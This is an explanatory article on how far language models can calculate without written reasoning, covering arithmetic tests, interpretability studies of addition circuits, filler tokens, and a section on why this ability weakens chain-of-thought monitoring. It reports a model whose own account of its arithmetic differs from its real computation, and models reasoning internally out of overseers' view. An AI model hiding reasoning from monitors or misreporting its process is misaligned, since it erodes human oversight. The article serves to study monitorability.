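Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested an early version of this idea in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They asked models ranging from under a billion to 175 billion parameters to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each, once with a chain of thought and once without. The two answers agreed more often as model size increased and less often as the sums got longer.

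How often a model gives the same answer with and without written steps is an indirect measure of how much it needs them. Two wrong answers to a long sum are rarely the same, so the answers agree mainly when both are right. Suppose a model gets 95% of sums right with written steps and 40% directly. Its answers then agree on between 35% and 40% of sums, and the disagreement reflects a need for the steps. If a weaker model gets 20% right with steps and 10% directly, its answers agree on about 10% of sums at most. By Lanham and colleagues' measure, the weaker model depends more on its reasoning, yet the reasoning improves its accuracy by only 10 percentage points, compared with 55 for the stronger model.

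They also ran a comparison on multiple-choice questions. On most of those tasks, the answers changed most often in a mid-sized model with about 13 billion parameters. That makes sense if models, as they grow, become able to use written steps well before they become able to replace them. Wei and colleagues had found a year earlier that very small models write reasoning too poor to help them, while very large models can often do without it.

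The same pattern should appear when the model stays the same and the difficulty varies. With or without chain-of-thought, a model does well on easy sums and fails on extremely long ones, so the steps matter only in the range between. A better model moves both ends of that range toward harder sums, so a particular sum can drop out of the range without the range getting narrower.

### What OpenAI found in its own models

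The most direct recent evidence comes from OpenAI. On 10 November 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki, and fourteen co-authors published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki 2026), which reports how several stages of a model's development affect what it can do without a chain of thought. The study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business news site Инк. Its main finding on direct answers is that they improve when the base model has lower perplexity and with some changes to the architecture.

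A base model is a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict ordinary text, and before any training in how to reason or hold a conversation. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts. If a text has *N* tokens and the model gives the *i*-th of them probability *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) / *N*).

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If it had given each token a probability of 1, the perplexity would be 1.

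Models that predict text better are likely to be better at direct arithmetic, because people rarely write out their working. An invoice lists the prices and then the total, and a results table gives the column and then the mean. To predict the total, a base model has to add up the prices in the forward passes available to it, with no written steps to help. So pretraining in effect contains a huge number of exercises in answering directly, and a model that predicts such text better must have become better at some of them.

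However, arithmetic contributes very little to perplexity. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the result of a calculation, and a model improves from giving the correct result a probability of 1% to giving it nearly 100%. The average log-probability per token then rises by 4.6/100,000, which lowers perplexity by about 0.005%, too little to notice in a published figure. If perplexity predicts direct arithmetic, it must be because whatever improves a model's general text prediction also improves its calculation, and that could fail for any particular operation.

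For the study's measure of direct-answer ability, the best description is in draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post that collects evidence for the same link. OpenAI, it notes, has published how its base models' perplexities relate to their time horizons without a chain of thought. A time horizon expresses ability as the length of the tasks a model can do, measured by how long people take over them. Researchers usually fit a curve such as

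success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks. The horizon *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This puts very different problems on one scale, which is convenient for tracking a trend and awkward for anyone who wants to know about long multiplication.

draganover concludes that better perplexity reliably increases what models can do without writing out their reasoning. The correlation may be strong, but models with lower perplexity tend to differ in other ways as well. They are often larger, and larger models usually have more layers. A correlation across such models can't separate the capability view from the depth view. For that, someone would have to train models with the same number of layers to different perplexities, or models of different depth to the same perplexity, and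 compare their direct answers.

The finding on architecture means that perplexity doesn't fully predict how well a model answers directly. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently made a change that lets models compute for longer before each token of their reasoning, and draganover cites press reports that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly. If extra computation per token improves direct answers more than perplexity would predict, then a shortage of serial steps partly limited earlier models.

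Pachocki and his co-authors connect reinforcement learning, along with training on text written by other models, to what they call controllability, meaning how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain of thought contains. They do not list it among the main causes of better direct answers. This agrees with Dalton's small experiment on Olmo-3, in which written steps brought a significant gain on addition problems only after reinforcement learning. Training that rewards correct final answers strongly encourages a model to use its written steps better, but does little to encourage answering without them unless the developer penalises length.

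Pachocki and his co-authors call their two measures imperfect proxies. They were interested in direct-answer ability as an indicator of how far people can follow a model's reasoning, and were not studying arithmetic.

### Did perplexity and direct arithmetic improve together?

OpenAI has also published perplexity figures for its models over time, which allow a rough check. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads them as showing that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model. On this reading, improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is very large.

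Direct multiplication in OpenAI's models seems to have followed a similar course. GPT-4 nearly always failed at multiplying two four-digit numbers, and GPT-5, after two more years of development, seems to have reached its limit at about the same size. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but they show no sign of a large improvement. GPT-5.5, which got a perfect direct score on a set of arithmetic problems that may have been much easier, came after pretraining had started to improve again.

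The figures also provide a way to test the theory. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar perplexities, so if perplexity determines how well a model does direct arithmetic, the older GPT-4.5 should be about as good at it. If GPT-4.5 is much worse, the difference is due to something that happened after pretraining or to a change in the architecture.

The yearly doubling of direct-answer time horizons that Ward, Gould and Woodruff found is harder to explain by lower perplexity. If that trend also holds for OpenAI's models alone, the horizon kept growing through years when perplexity hardly changed, so lower perplexity cannot have been the only cause.

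Perplexity figures are also easy to misread. Suppose two models assign the same total probability to a text, with a natural logarithm of −500. If one model splits the text into 250 tokens, its average loss is 2 per token and its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other splits it into 200 longer tokens, its average loss is 2.5 and its perplexity is about 12.2, although the two predict the text equally well. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published series may not correct for this. He also reports that OpenAI admits to having used only a small amount of held-out text, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact explains the shape of the curve, though thezvi doubts this. Such problems could produce a flat stretch followed by a steep one, so the agreement with the multiplication scores is suggestive at best.

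### Chains of facts

Informal tests from September 2026 show how far the limit moved between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the later GPT-6 Astra. The tester gave both models 24 questions that require several steps of thought and told them not to reason and to give the final answer in the first token. Each model answered every question at least 20 times, giving 540 answers per model, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for all of them. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

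Most of the questions are "multi-hop", meaning that the answer to one part is needed to look up the next. A simple example in the same style is "Which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the name of France's capital?" The capital is Paris, which has five letters, and element 5 is boron. The tester's own questions were longer. The table gives the share of correct answers on seven of them that the tester chose as especially instructive.

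| Question | Astra | Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used for sake | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| The same, with the grain described through a country's flag and its national drink | 100% | 5% | 20 |
| Element whose atomic number is the number of letters in the surname of the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named | 100% | 30% | 20 |
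| The same, with Belgrade described as the last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Decode a short message, given another coded message and its solution | 0% | 0% | 20 |

The four element questions are the most useful because each adds one look-up to the start of the previous question. Sol answers correctly three times in ten when it starts from Belgrade and almost never when it starts further back. Astra can handle more look-ups. Its scores for the Danube and Ulm versions are too close to tell apart with 50 answers each, but the drop from 62% to 20% in the last step is too large to be due to chance.

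That drop is informative because any current model can recall the added fact, Einstein's birthplace. If look-ups failed independently, adding one that succeeds 99% of the time would lower the score only from 62% to about 61%. Astra seems to lack the capacity to complete this look-up along with all the others before it has to answer. The tester estimates the limit at about four to five look-ups for Astra and two to three for Sol when some of the facts are fairly rare.

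The first six questions require recall, some spelling, and in four cases counting the letters of a name, but little arithmetic. Even matching an atomic number to an element is recall. The tests therefore measure how many dependent steps a model can take at once, not whether it can do the steps of a calculation.

The coded message does call for calculation. In the example that the models received, each pair of coded letters stands for the letter halfway between them in the alphabet. The pair "oy" stands for *t*, because *o* is the 15th letter and *y* the 25th, and their average is 20. The message to decode contains 27 such pairs. No average depends on any other, so a network that had found the rule could compute them all in the same few layers. Both models failed every time, and a shortage of layers for the averages doesn't explain that very well. Neither does a lack of the answer in public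 text, because OpenAI published this puzzle with its solution in 2024, when it announced its first reasoning model. A model has to discover the rule from a single example and then apply it, and apparently neither model can do that without writing out the steps.

OpenAI has attributed Astra's gains to greater intelligence rather than to its architecture. The tester objected that this hardly explains them, since something specific in the network must allow it to retrieve more facts and do more with them in each pass. The same objection applies to the capability view as a whole. We can infer from a trend that the next model will probably do more without written steps, but the trend doesn't explain what changed inside the model.

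### Forty minutes of mathematics

The largest reported jump in direct-answer ability is in competition mathematics. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote in early September 2026, shortly after Astra's release, that the model seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". By initial estimates, Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought is about 30 minutes, compared with two to three minutes for earlier models.

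The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, came to a similar result on 2 December 2026. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that without written working, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take six minutes at most. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and Astra itself answers in far less than 40 minutes.

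An increase from 6 to 40 minutes is 2.7 doublings, and one from 2 to 30 is 3.9. At Ward and colleagues' rate of about one doubling a year, Astra is roughly three to four years ahead of the trend. A jump is consistent with the capability view, which does not depend on smooth progress. But Astra combines better pretraining with a reported change in architecture, and the published results do not separate their effects.

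The 40 minutes is not a general limit below which Astra no longer needs written steps, as the multi-hop questions show. With *h* = 40 and, for illustration, *b* = 1, the time-horizon formula gives a success rate of about 95% on a task that takes a person two minutes. According to the tester, someone who knows the relevant facts could answer any of the element questions in less than two minutes, yet Astra answers the longest one correctly only 20% of the time.

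The time a person takes to solve a problem is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model, because people and models are slow at different things. A student may spend half an hour looking for the right approach to a competition problem and then need only a few lines to carry it out. A model trained on thousands of similar solutions may recognise the approach immediately. This doesn't help with the multi-hop questions, where the approach is already clear and each step depends on the result of the previous one.

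Memorised answers could also explain the mathematics scores. Competition problems and their solutions are widely available online, and the researcher behind the multi-hop tests first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the problems used to estimate its horizon. Astra also clearly outperformed Sol on newly written questions, which largely removed this suspicion. That result does not show how much of the 40 minutes comes from familiar problems, though. Memorisation is less of a worry for school-level word problems, because Astra's high direct score was on GSM1k, a set written to test whether models had memorised GSM8K.

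### Why developers track direct-answer ability

Developers and governments measure this mainly because it affects oversight. In July 2025, about forty researchers argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that a chain of thought gives people an opportunity to see what an AI system is planning. A model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, which could change, or because it cannot do the task otherwise. The second reason is more dependable. The researchers point out that in a transformer, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, so on a hard enough task the model has to write some of its reasoning where people can read it. People may still not understand that text, and other relevant reasoning may stay inside the network. The researchers also said that this safeguard will cover fewer tasks as models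 learn to do more complex reasoning internally.

By the end of 2026, Korbak and Pachocki, who co-wrote that paper, had also worked on the OpenAI study, which concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several properties oversight relies on are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report published with it, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

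Outsiders can check little of this. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish monitorability evaluations in the system cards for new models, and suggested including tests of reasoning within a single forward pass. In December 2026, draganover was still urging laboratories to publish how their base models' perplexity relates to direct-answer ability, and could name only OpenAI as having done so. The leading companies also do not disclose how many layers their models have or how many times they run those layers. When a new model directly answers a problem that its predecessor had to work through in writing, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from extra serial computation.

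### How fast the limit can move

A general trend in direct-answer ability may hide large differences between kinds of calculation. Chained sums have the most room for improvement. Because numbers can be added in pairs, a model that learns to fit one more round of additions into a forward pass can add twice as many numbers. Doubling the length of such sums every year would take one additional round a year. Better training could achieve that without adding layers, as long as the network has spare ones.

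Extra depth helps much less with iterated computation that has no shortcut. If the task is to square a number repeatedly under a modulus whose factors are unknown, each extra round gets a network only one squaring further, so doubling the number of squarings requires twice as many sequential operations. The number a network can handle can still rise for a while as training makes better use of the existing layers, but it can't keep doubling every year unless serial depth does too, and serial depth has grown only slowly so far.

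Astra does far better on school-level word problems than on the serial hash task, roughly as one would expect from this difference. The word problems have few operations, and often some of them can be done in parallel. Averaging the two results into a single score for direct-answer ability would hide how much worse Astra does on serial calculation.

As models improve, people give them longer calculations. If the six-step limit that Sinha and colleagues measured for direct answers doubled every year, it would take about eight and a half years to reach the 2,176 steps that GPT-5 managed with reasoning in 2025, and models that reason in writing are improving too. Every leading model may soon be able to add ten numbers without written steps, but each will still need them for the longest sums it can do.

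## What a model computes when it answers at once

If a model gives the right total for ten numbers without writing anything down, the total does not show how the model got it. The model may have added the numbers one after another in successive layers, combined approximate rules about the size of the total and its last digit, or, for a small sum, recalled an answer stored during training. Each method should fail differently as sums get longer. A network that adds step by step eventually runs out of layers, approximate rules become less reliable, and recall fails on any sum that was not in the training text. Researchers examine the vectors inside a model to find out which method it uses.

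### Reading and changing the vectors

Bai and colleagues used a probe to estimate the running sums in their multiplication network. For thousands of problems like (17 + 25 − 8) × 3, researchers could record the vector at the last position after every layer and train a probe to predict the first sum, which is 42 in this example. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains that if a simple probe succeeds, the vectors contain that value in an easily accessible form. But the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing part of the network's state during the calculation and checking whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they copy a vector from the run on one problem into the run on another. In ablation, they set a component's output to zero or to its average over many problems.

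A probe can miss a value that is present in a model's vectors, or seem to find one that the model hasn't computed. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested probes on a digit copied from the question, which requires no calculation. Merin wrote sets of ten word problems that were identical except for that digit, so any difference between their vectors at the end of the prompt had to come from it. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe that used these differences identified the digit 85% of the time on average. An ordinary probe, which uses one problem at a time, was right between 13% and 27% of the time, and guessing would give 10%. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model computed the value, because every token that Merin varied left a trace at the end of the prompt, even an irrelevant colour word. A probe that seems to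 find the sum 42 may be responding to traces of 17 and 25.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced individual calculations through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable pattern, and diagrammed which features influenced which others as the answer was computed. They tested the diagrams by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

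To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". The other path determines the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". The two results together give 95.

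In school addition, 6 + 9 = 15 carries a 1 to the tens column. This method uses an estimate of the sum's size instead of a carry. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the correct sum. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the method selects 95. An estimate of 89 would have selected 85, which is wrong by exactly ten. The network can compute the estimate and the last digit in the same layers because neither depends on the other.

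When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the explanation was wrong. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain sums by imitating people's explanations but learns to do them through a separate process. An explanation given after a direct answer is therefore poor evidence of how the network calculated it.

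The last-digit feature is active in citations to the journal *Polymer* as well as in written sums. Volume 36 of the journal appeared in 1995, and to predict that year, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the last digit comes from 9 + 9 = 18. The swap should not have had such an orderly effect if the model had memorised only whole citations. The model seems to have memorised the table of one-digit sums, which it reuses in many contexts.

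A third example involves an intermediate result. The model correctly completes (4 + 5) × 3 with 27. In its diagram, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. They also activate features that use 9 as an intermediate step when other features indicate that a multiplication follows. This suggests that a general-purpose model can do two dependent operations in one forward pass. However, the evidence is selective. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the published diagrams capture only a small part of what happens in the model.

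### Many rules or one rotation

Two other groups examined addition in models with published weights and described it quite differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on problems with two numbers and one of the four basic operations. They patched components one at a time to find the ones that matter. In the smaller Llama model, the components they selected account for 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score the model gives the correct answer. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough.

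Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, so it contributes to 226 − 68 = 158. Others are active when the first number is even, or when a number falls within some range. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer usually scores highest because it fits the most rules. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a rule, though they counted a neuron as matched if 60% of the problems that activated it fit the rule.

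The 96% shows that they found the right components, but it doesn't show that the rules explain what those components do. Ablation is better evidence for the rules. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and had less effect on other problems. The loss was only partial because several rules support each answer. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support in total.

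Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that the neurons carry out a single procedure. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, on which the models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. They found that the vector for a number *a* is approximately a fixed combination of nine values: *a* itself and, for each period *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100, the pair

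cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*).

Each pair gives a position on a dial that completes one turn every *T* numbers. A dial combined with the steadily growing *a* traces a helix. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles on each dial. For 36 + 59, the angles on the dial with period 10 are 216° and 324°. Their sum is 540°, one full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5. On the dial with period 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, and their sum of 342° is the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the second dial, compared with 36° on the first, so the network would have to read the second dial precisely to rely on it alone. As in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a coarse measurement gives the approximate size of the sum and a finer one gives its last digit.

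In GPT-J, attention moves the two numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14 of 28. Layers 14 to 18 combine them, and layers 19 to 27 turn the result into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector for the first number with its nine-value approximation, which kept 86% of the original's effect on the correct answer. When they modelled the important neurons' inputs with the same periodic functions, the model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. However, they could not isolate the step in which the network adds the angles. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. On some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a standard way of compressing the vectors to the same size.

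The two accounts overlap. A neuron that is active when a number is even can be described as following a rule or as responding to the dial with period 2. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues consider such periodic patterns only part of a larger mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that theirs may be one method among several. The pentagons that Bai and colleagues found in a network trained only on multiplication similarly combine parity with the remainder after division by 5.

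On either account, a small sum takes few serial steps, because the dials can turn and the rules can act in parallel. This is consistent with the depth view. Nikankin and colleagues' results favour the training view. In earlier versions of Pythia saved during training, they found that the model began learning these rules early and gradually added to them. They suggest that better arithmetic may require fundamental changes in training or architecture. The capability view gets only limited support, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model still relies on heuristics rather than an exact method, despite having almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one.

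### Three numbers at one position

When a transformer computes 42 + 20 − 15, the vector at the position of the 20 could already hold the intermediate result, 62, before the network processes the 15. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers and represents each number up to 999 as a single token.

They removed as much of the information flow between positions as they could while keeping the model's answers correct. For the first 15 layers, they replaced the vector at each position with its average over many problems that had the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The averaged vector still contains the information that the problem is a sum of three numbers, but not the values of the other two. In the next two layers, only the last position could receive information from the others, and after that it received no more.

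The table shows what percentage of the time the full model was correct and what percentage of those correct answers the reduced network also gave.

| Problem | Full model correct | Kept by the reduced network |
|---|---|---|
| A + B + C | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| A + B − C | 93.2 | 94.4 |
| A − B + C | 29.6 | 31.2 |
| A + B, described as "the sum of" | 100 | 100 |
| A + B, as a story about cookies | 99.8 | 0.5 |
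| A + B, as a short Python program | 99.9 | 0.1 |

The network therefore does not need to compute A + B at an earlier position. It can bring all three numbers to the last position within two layers and do the arithmetic there. The full model seems to use this route too, because cutting the last position's attention to the other tokens in only the first of these two layers caused a large drop in performance on every task. The correct answer becomes clearly visible at the last position around layer 24. If the operands arrive in layers 15 and 16, the two additions together take roughly eight layers.

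Half of the layers seem to contribute nothing that depends on how the numbers combine, so the model has far fewer layers available for arithmetic than its total. But Mamidanna and colleagues suspect that the model starts combining the numbers late because of its training, not its architecture. Training rewards the model at every position for predicting the next token, and a partial sum rarely helps with that before the equals sign.

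The last two rows of the table show a limit to this result. Adding two numbers in a story is no harder as arithmetic than adding them outside one, and the full model almost never fails at it, but the reduced network gets nearly all of these problems wrong. The model evidently needs its early layers to work out from the wording what to add.

### Looking for the steps of a longer chain

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, looked for intermediate results in longer chains. In a typical problem, *E* = 8; *D* = *E* − 5; *C* = *D* + 2; *B* = *C* + 5; *A* = *B* − 1, and the model must give *A* immediately. The values are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. Yu kept every value between 0 and 19 and trained a separate probe at each layer to predict each variable's value from the vector at the last position of the prompt.

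Yu compared Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model simply told to answer directly, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that Deng and colleagues had trained on GSM8K by gradually removing the written steps. The table gives both models' accuracy in percent, including on problems with the equations in reverse order.

| Equations | Qwen | Qwen, reversed | Mistral | Mistral, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
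| 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 78.2 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 31.9 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 4.8 | 1.8 |

In Qwen, the probes found the starting value and the final answer in the later layers, but when there was more than one intermediate value, they found hardly any of them. In Mistral, each value began to appear in a later layer than the one before. Detection of the second value rose sharply from about layer 20 of 32 with three equations, and from about layer 23 with four. With five, no layers were left for the last two values. Mistral gave far fewer correct answers than Qwen even though the probes showed it working step by step, but Qwen is also ten times as large.

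The Mistral result illustrates the depth view about as directly as any result so far, because the calculation visibly runs out of layers. But the network did most of the chain in only its last dozen or so layers, so starting earlier would have left room for more steps.

Qwen's 65% accuracy on random problems with 20 possible answers is hard to explain if it guessed from experience, as Yu suspects it did. Qwen may instead have computed the answers without the intermediate values. Since each variable is the previous one plus or minus a number, *A* is 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1. A network can add these five numbers in any order or grouping, without ever producing the 5 or the 10 that the probes were looking for. But such a sum is the same in either direction, and reversing the equations cut Qwen's accuracy from 65% to 15%, so Qwen cannot have relied on this method alone, and nobody has established what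 it does.

The shortcut fails when a variable comes after a minus sign. If *E* = 8, *D* = 12 − *E* and *C* = *D* + 3, then *C* is 7, but adding 8, 12 and 3 gives 23. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) reports that leading models of the time had trouble with this kind of problem, and concludes that they relied on shortcuts when they answered directly. Pan and colleagues describe the shortcut as treating operations as if their order did not matter, which works for problems in a fixed format but fails when the equations are shuffled.

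Merin looked for a hidden intermediate step both by using probes and by changing the model's internal vectors. The problems have two steps: *b* is the sum or difference of two digits, and *a* is a third digit plus or minus *b*. When Qwen2.5-7B had to give *a* directly, a standard probe identified *b* at the end of the prompt up to 58% of the time. To test whether the model passed *b* along to the answer, Merin replaced the vectors at all five positions between the equation for *b* and the answer, in every layer, with those from another problem. If it had passed *b* through these positions, the answer should have changed to match the other problem's *b*, but this happened in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. Changing the vectors at one of the original digits changed the answer as predicted in 88% to 90% of cases. The model may still form a weak early signal of the final answer, but it does not pass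 *b* towards the answer as a separate result.

The same model does use a hidden intermediate result when it recalls facts. To complete a sentence about the capital of the country in which a given city lies, it has to identify the country, which it never writes. When Merin replaced the part of the vector that represents the country, at the city's name, the model usually named the other country's capital. At the end of the prompt, a probe could still identify the country at least 92% of the time, but changing the vectors there had no effect. (In a looped model, Merin found only faint signs of an intermediate sum and could not establish whether the network used it.)

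The difference between the two tasks may come from training. The country a city is in helps a model predict many kinds of text after the city's name, so training reinforces recalling the country at that point. But the sum of two digits is seldom useful until someone asks for it.

### From small sums to long chains

The method that Lindsey and colleagues found for 36 + 59 would not extend easily to longer numbers. An estimate of the size and an exact last digit are enough for a two-digit answer, but they would leave most of the middle digits of a nine-digit sum undetermined. In the studies of heuristics, helices and three-number sums, Llama, Pythia and GPT-J received each number as a single token. Longer numbers are split into several tokens, and the network has to handle carries between them. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) probes for these carries when models add several numbers. It attributes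 wrong digits mainly to wrong carries, on the assumption that models usually add the digits within a column correctly. This fits the close-carry errors that Bie and colleagues found in much larger models.

Approximate methods also become less accurate when a network chains them. Suppose each addition contributes a typical error of 2 to the size estimate, and the errors are independent. The typical error after *n* additions is then 2√*n*, or about 4.9 after six. At that point the estimate is often off by more than 5, the most that the last-digit path can correct, and the model picks a total that is wrong by ten. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how such errors build up in a real model. If they do build up this way, written steps could help even a network with plenty of layers, because they fix each value exactly.

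Studies of multi-step recall and planning support both the depth view and the training view. Pan and colleagues describe work by Biran and colleagues on questions that require two look-ups. Many errors occurred because the network completed the first look-up too late, and copying the vectors from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected many of these errors, as the depth view predicts. Pan and colleagues also cite Yao and colleagues' finding that the training data needed for hidden chains grows exponentially with the number of steps, unless training moves from easy problems to hard ones. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested planning within a single forward pass in models ranging from small transformers to pretrained language models. The models learned deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested, but they fell well short of small transformers that Saparov and colleagues had trained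 on gradually harder problems, which planned at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. A lack of layers cannot explain why large pretrained models do worse than these small ones.

Size matters for direct answers within one family of models. Yu tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and only the largest solved more than half of the five-equation problems without written steps. The capability view predicts this improvement, but the probes showed no sign that the largest model had learned to go through the steps in order.

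Current models such as GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are much better than any of these at answering directly. Outsiders cannot probe or patch either model because they don't have access to its vectors. Astra's perfect score on chains of ten look-ups suggests that it passes hidden results from one step to the next more reliably than Qwen2.5-7B does, but the score cannot show at which layers this happens or whether Astra does the same when the steps are sums.

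## Whether extra tokens or repeated layers can replace written steps

A chain of thought gives a model intermediate results that it can read back and many more forward passes before the answer. If the extra passes alone explained the benefit, a row of dots would help as much as correct written steps. Developers could also leave out the extra tokens and run each token through the same layers several times. Researchers have tried both methods on arithmetic.

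### Why dots add width but not depth

Filler tokens are tokens without relevant content, such as dots or "1 2 3 4", placed between the question and the answer. Each one has its own vector in every layer, so the network has more places to store and process information. If a 60-layer network is given ten dots before the answer, it computes 11 × 60 = 660 vectors from the last token of the question onwards, instead of 60. But the longest chain of dependent steps is still 60 layers, because a result computed at one dot is available to later positions only in higher layers.

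If the model writes ten tokens of working instead, the chain can be up to 660 layers long, because each written result enters the next pass at layer 1. A dot also enters at layer 1, but it carries no result because it is the same whatever the network has computed.

Filler should therefore help with calculations that have many independent parts. For (17 + 25 − 8) × 3, a network could compute 17 × 3, 25 × 3 and 8 × 3 at three different dots and combine the results at a fourth. Filler should help much less with repeated squaring, where each result depends on the one before. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) make the same point about circuits in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. If the number of filler tokens grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, the tokens make the circuit wider but not deeper, so the transformer stays within TC0.

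### Teaching a small transformer to use dots

Pfau and colleagues looked for a task that a small transformer could do with dots but not without them. In their main task, 3SUM, the input is a list of short digit sequences, and the transformer must decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the last three add up to 10 in both positions (1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7).

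A list of twelve items contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs. With enough dots, a network can add one pair at each dot in a single layer. In the next layer, it can check at every dot at once whether a third item brings the total to zero. At the final position, it then only has to detect whether there was a match at any dot.

Each network had four layers and 34 million parameters and was trained on 10 million problems. For the network that used dots, half of the training examples had dots before the answer, and the other half had a written chain listing the sums of the pairs. With lists of six items, networks learned the task with or without dots. With lists of twelve, the network with dots was always right, while the one without scored 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

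In a second task, the network had to count the pairs that add up to zero, but all the digits had been shifted by one of ten fixed patterns, which was identified only at the end of the input. The filler in this task repeated the input with dots in between. The best networks scored 78.7% without intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a written chain, so filler provided about 90% of the gain from written steps.

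Networks learned to use filler only with certain kinds of training data. Without any written chains in the training data, accuracy on lists of fourteen stayed at about 71%, no better than answering at once. When the training data had written chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones, eight of nine networks failed to learn to use filler. Filler computation has to run in parallel, so networks apparently need examples whose steps can also run in parallel, and ordinary explanations of calculations rarely have such steps.

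### Filler and repeated questions in large models

The first tests on large models without special training found no benefit from filler tokens. In a 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues, dots did not improve LaMDA's performance on word problems. Pfau and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Lanham and colleagues and by Kshitij Sachan, in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately.

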